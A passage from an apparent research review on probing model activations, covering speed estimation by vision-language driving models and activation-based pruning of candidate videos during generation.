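Vision-language models for driving also show a gap between what a probe can read and what the model outputs. These models answer questions about camera images and are not world models, so the comparison with generators is only an analogy. In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) gave them five frames from a moving car, half a second apart, and asked how fast the car was going. Linear probes on the activations were off by 4.7 to 5.8 km/h on average, while the models' answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. The speed of other vehicles was only weakly readable.

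Some of the gap comes from calibration. The probes were fitted on 6,000 labelled examples from the same collection of drives, while the models had to answer in km/h without any such examples. Fine-tuning results support this reading, since fine-tuning raised one model's score from 40.9% to 90.1% on a simpler question with three speed classes.

Predicting the car's speed three seconds ahead was harder. Even the best model's error was 6.5 km/h larger than the error from assuming the speed stays the same. Fine-tuning improved these predictions, but most of the gain remained when Winter and colleagues shuffled the frames, so the models had learned little about how speed was changing. Future speed depends on the driver's decisions as well as on physics, but this is another case where a model represents the current state without predicting well what comes next.

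### Dropping weak candidates during generation

A plausibility signal can be useful even if it is weak evidence that the model has learned physical laws. Tang and colleagues use one to save computation. The usual way to get a more plausible video is to generate several in full and keep the best. They instead start four videos and score them partway through with a small network that reads the generator's activations at block 10. They trained this network on videos that people had rated for physical common sense. They drop two candidates after 20 of the 50 denoising steps and one more after 30, which reduces the total from 200 passes through the generator to 120.

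On CogVideoX-2B, this cut the time per prompt from 778 to 490 seconds. The finished videos scored 0.515 on PhyGenBench, a set of 160 prompts about physical phenomena. Running all four candidates to the end and using the network to pick one gave the same score, while dropping candidates at random gave 0.490.

The reported score for a single video is much lower, at 0.370, and Tang and colleagues credit much of the improvement to generating several candidates. That can't explain the random version's improvement, because picking one of four videos at random is no better on average than generating one. The 0.370 comes from the benchmark's own publication, so different settings probably explain most of the gap. The signal in the activations accounts for the difference between 0.490 and 0.515, which is small for 160 prompts.

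Results on larger models were mixed. Selection raised the score of Wan 2.1 from 0.569 to 0.612, but that of CogVideoX-5B only from 0.363 to 0.365. Adjusting the noisy latent during generation to increase the small network's score raised CogVideoX-5B's result to 0.496 but brought no further gain on Wan. Tang and colleagues compared their readout with one on the noised latent, but not with one on the clean-sample estimate, the baseline that Ghorbani argues for. The missing comparison matters less for saving computation than for claims about hidden knowledge, because a ranking can be useful wherever it comes from. It would matter for saving computation if scoring the estimate ranked the candidates better.
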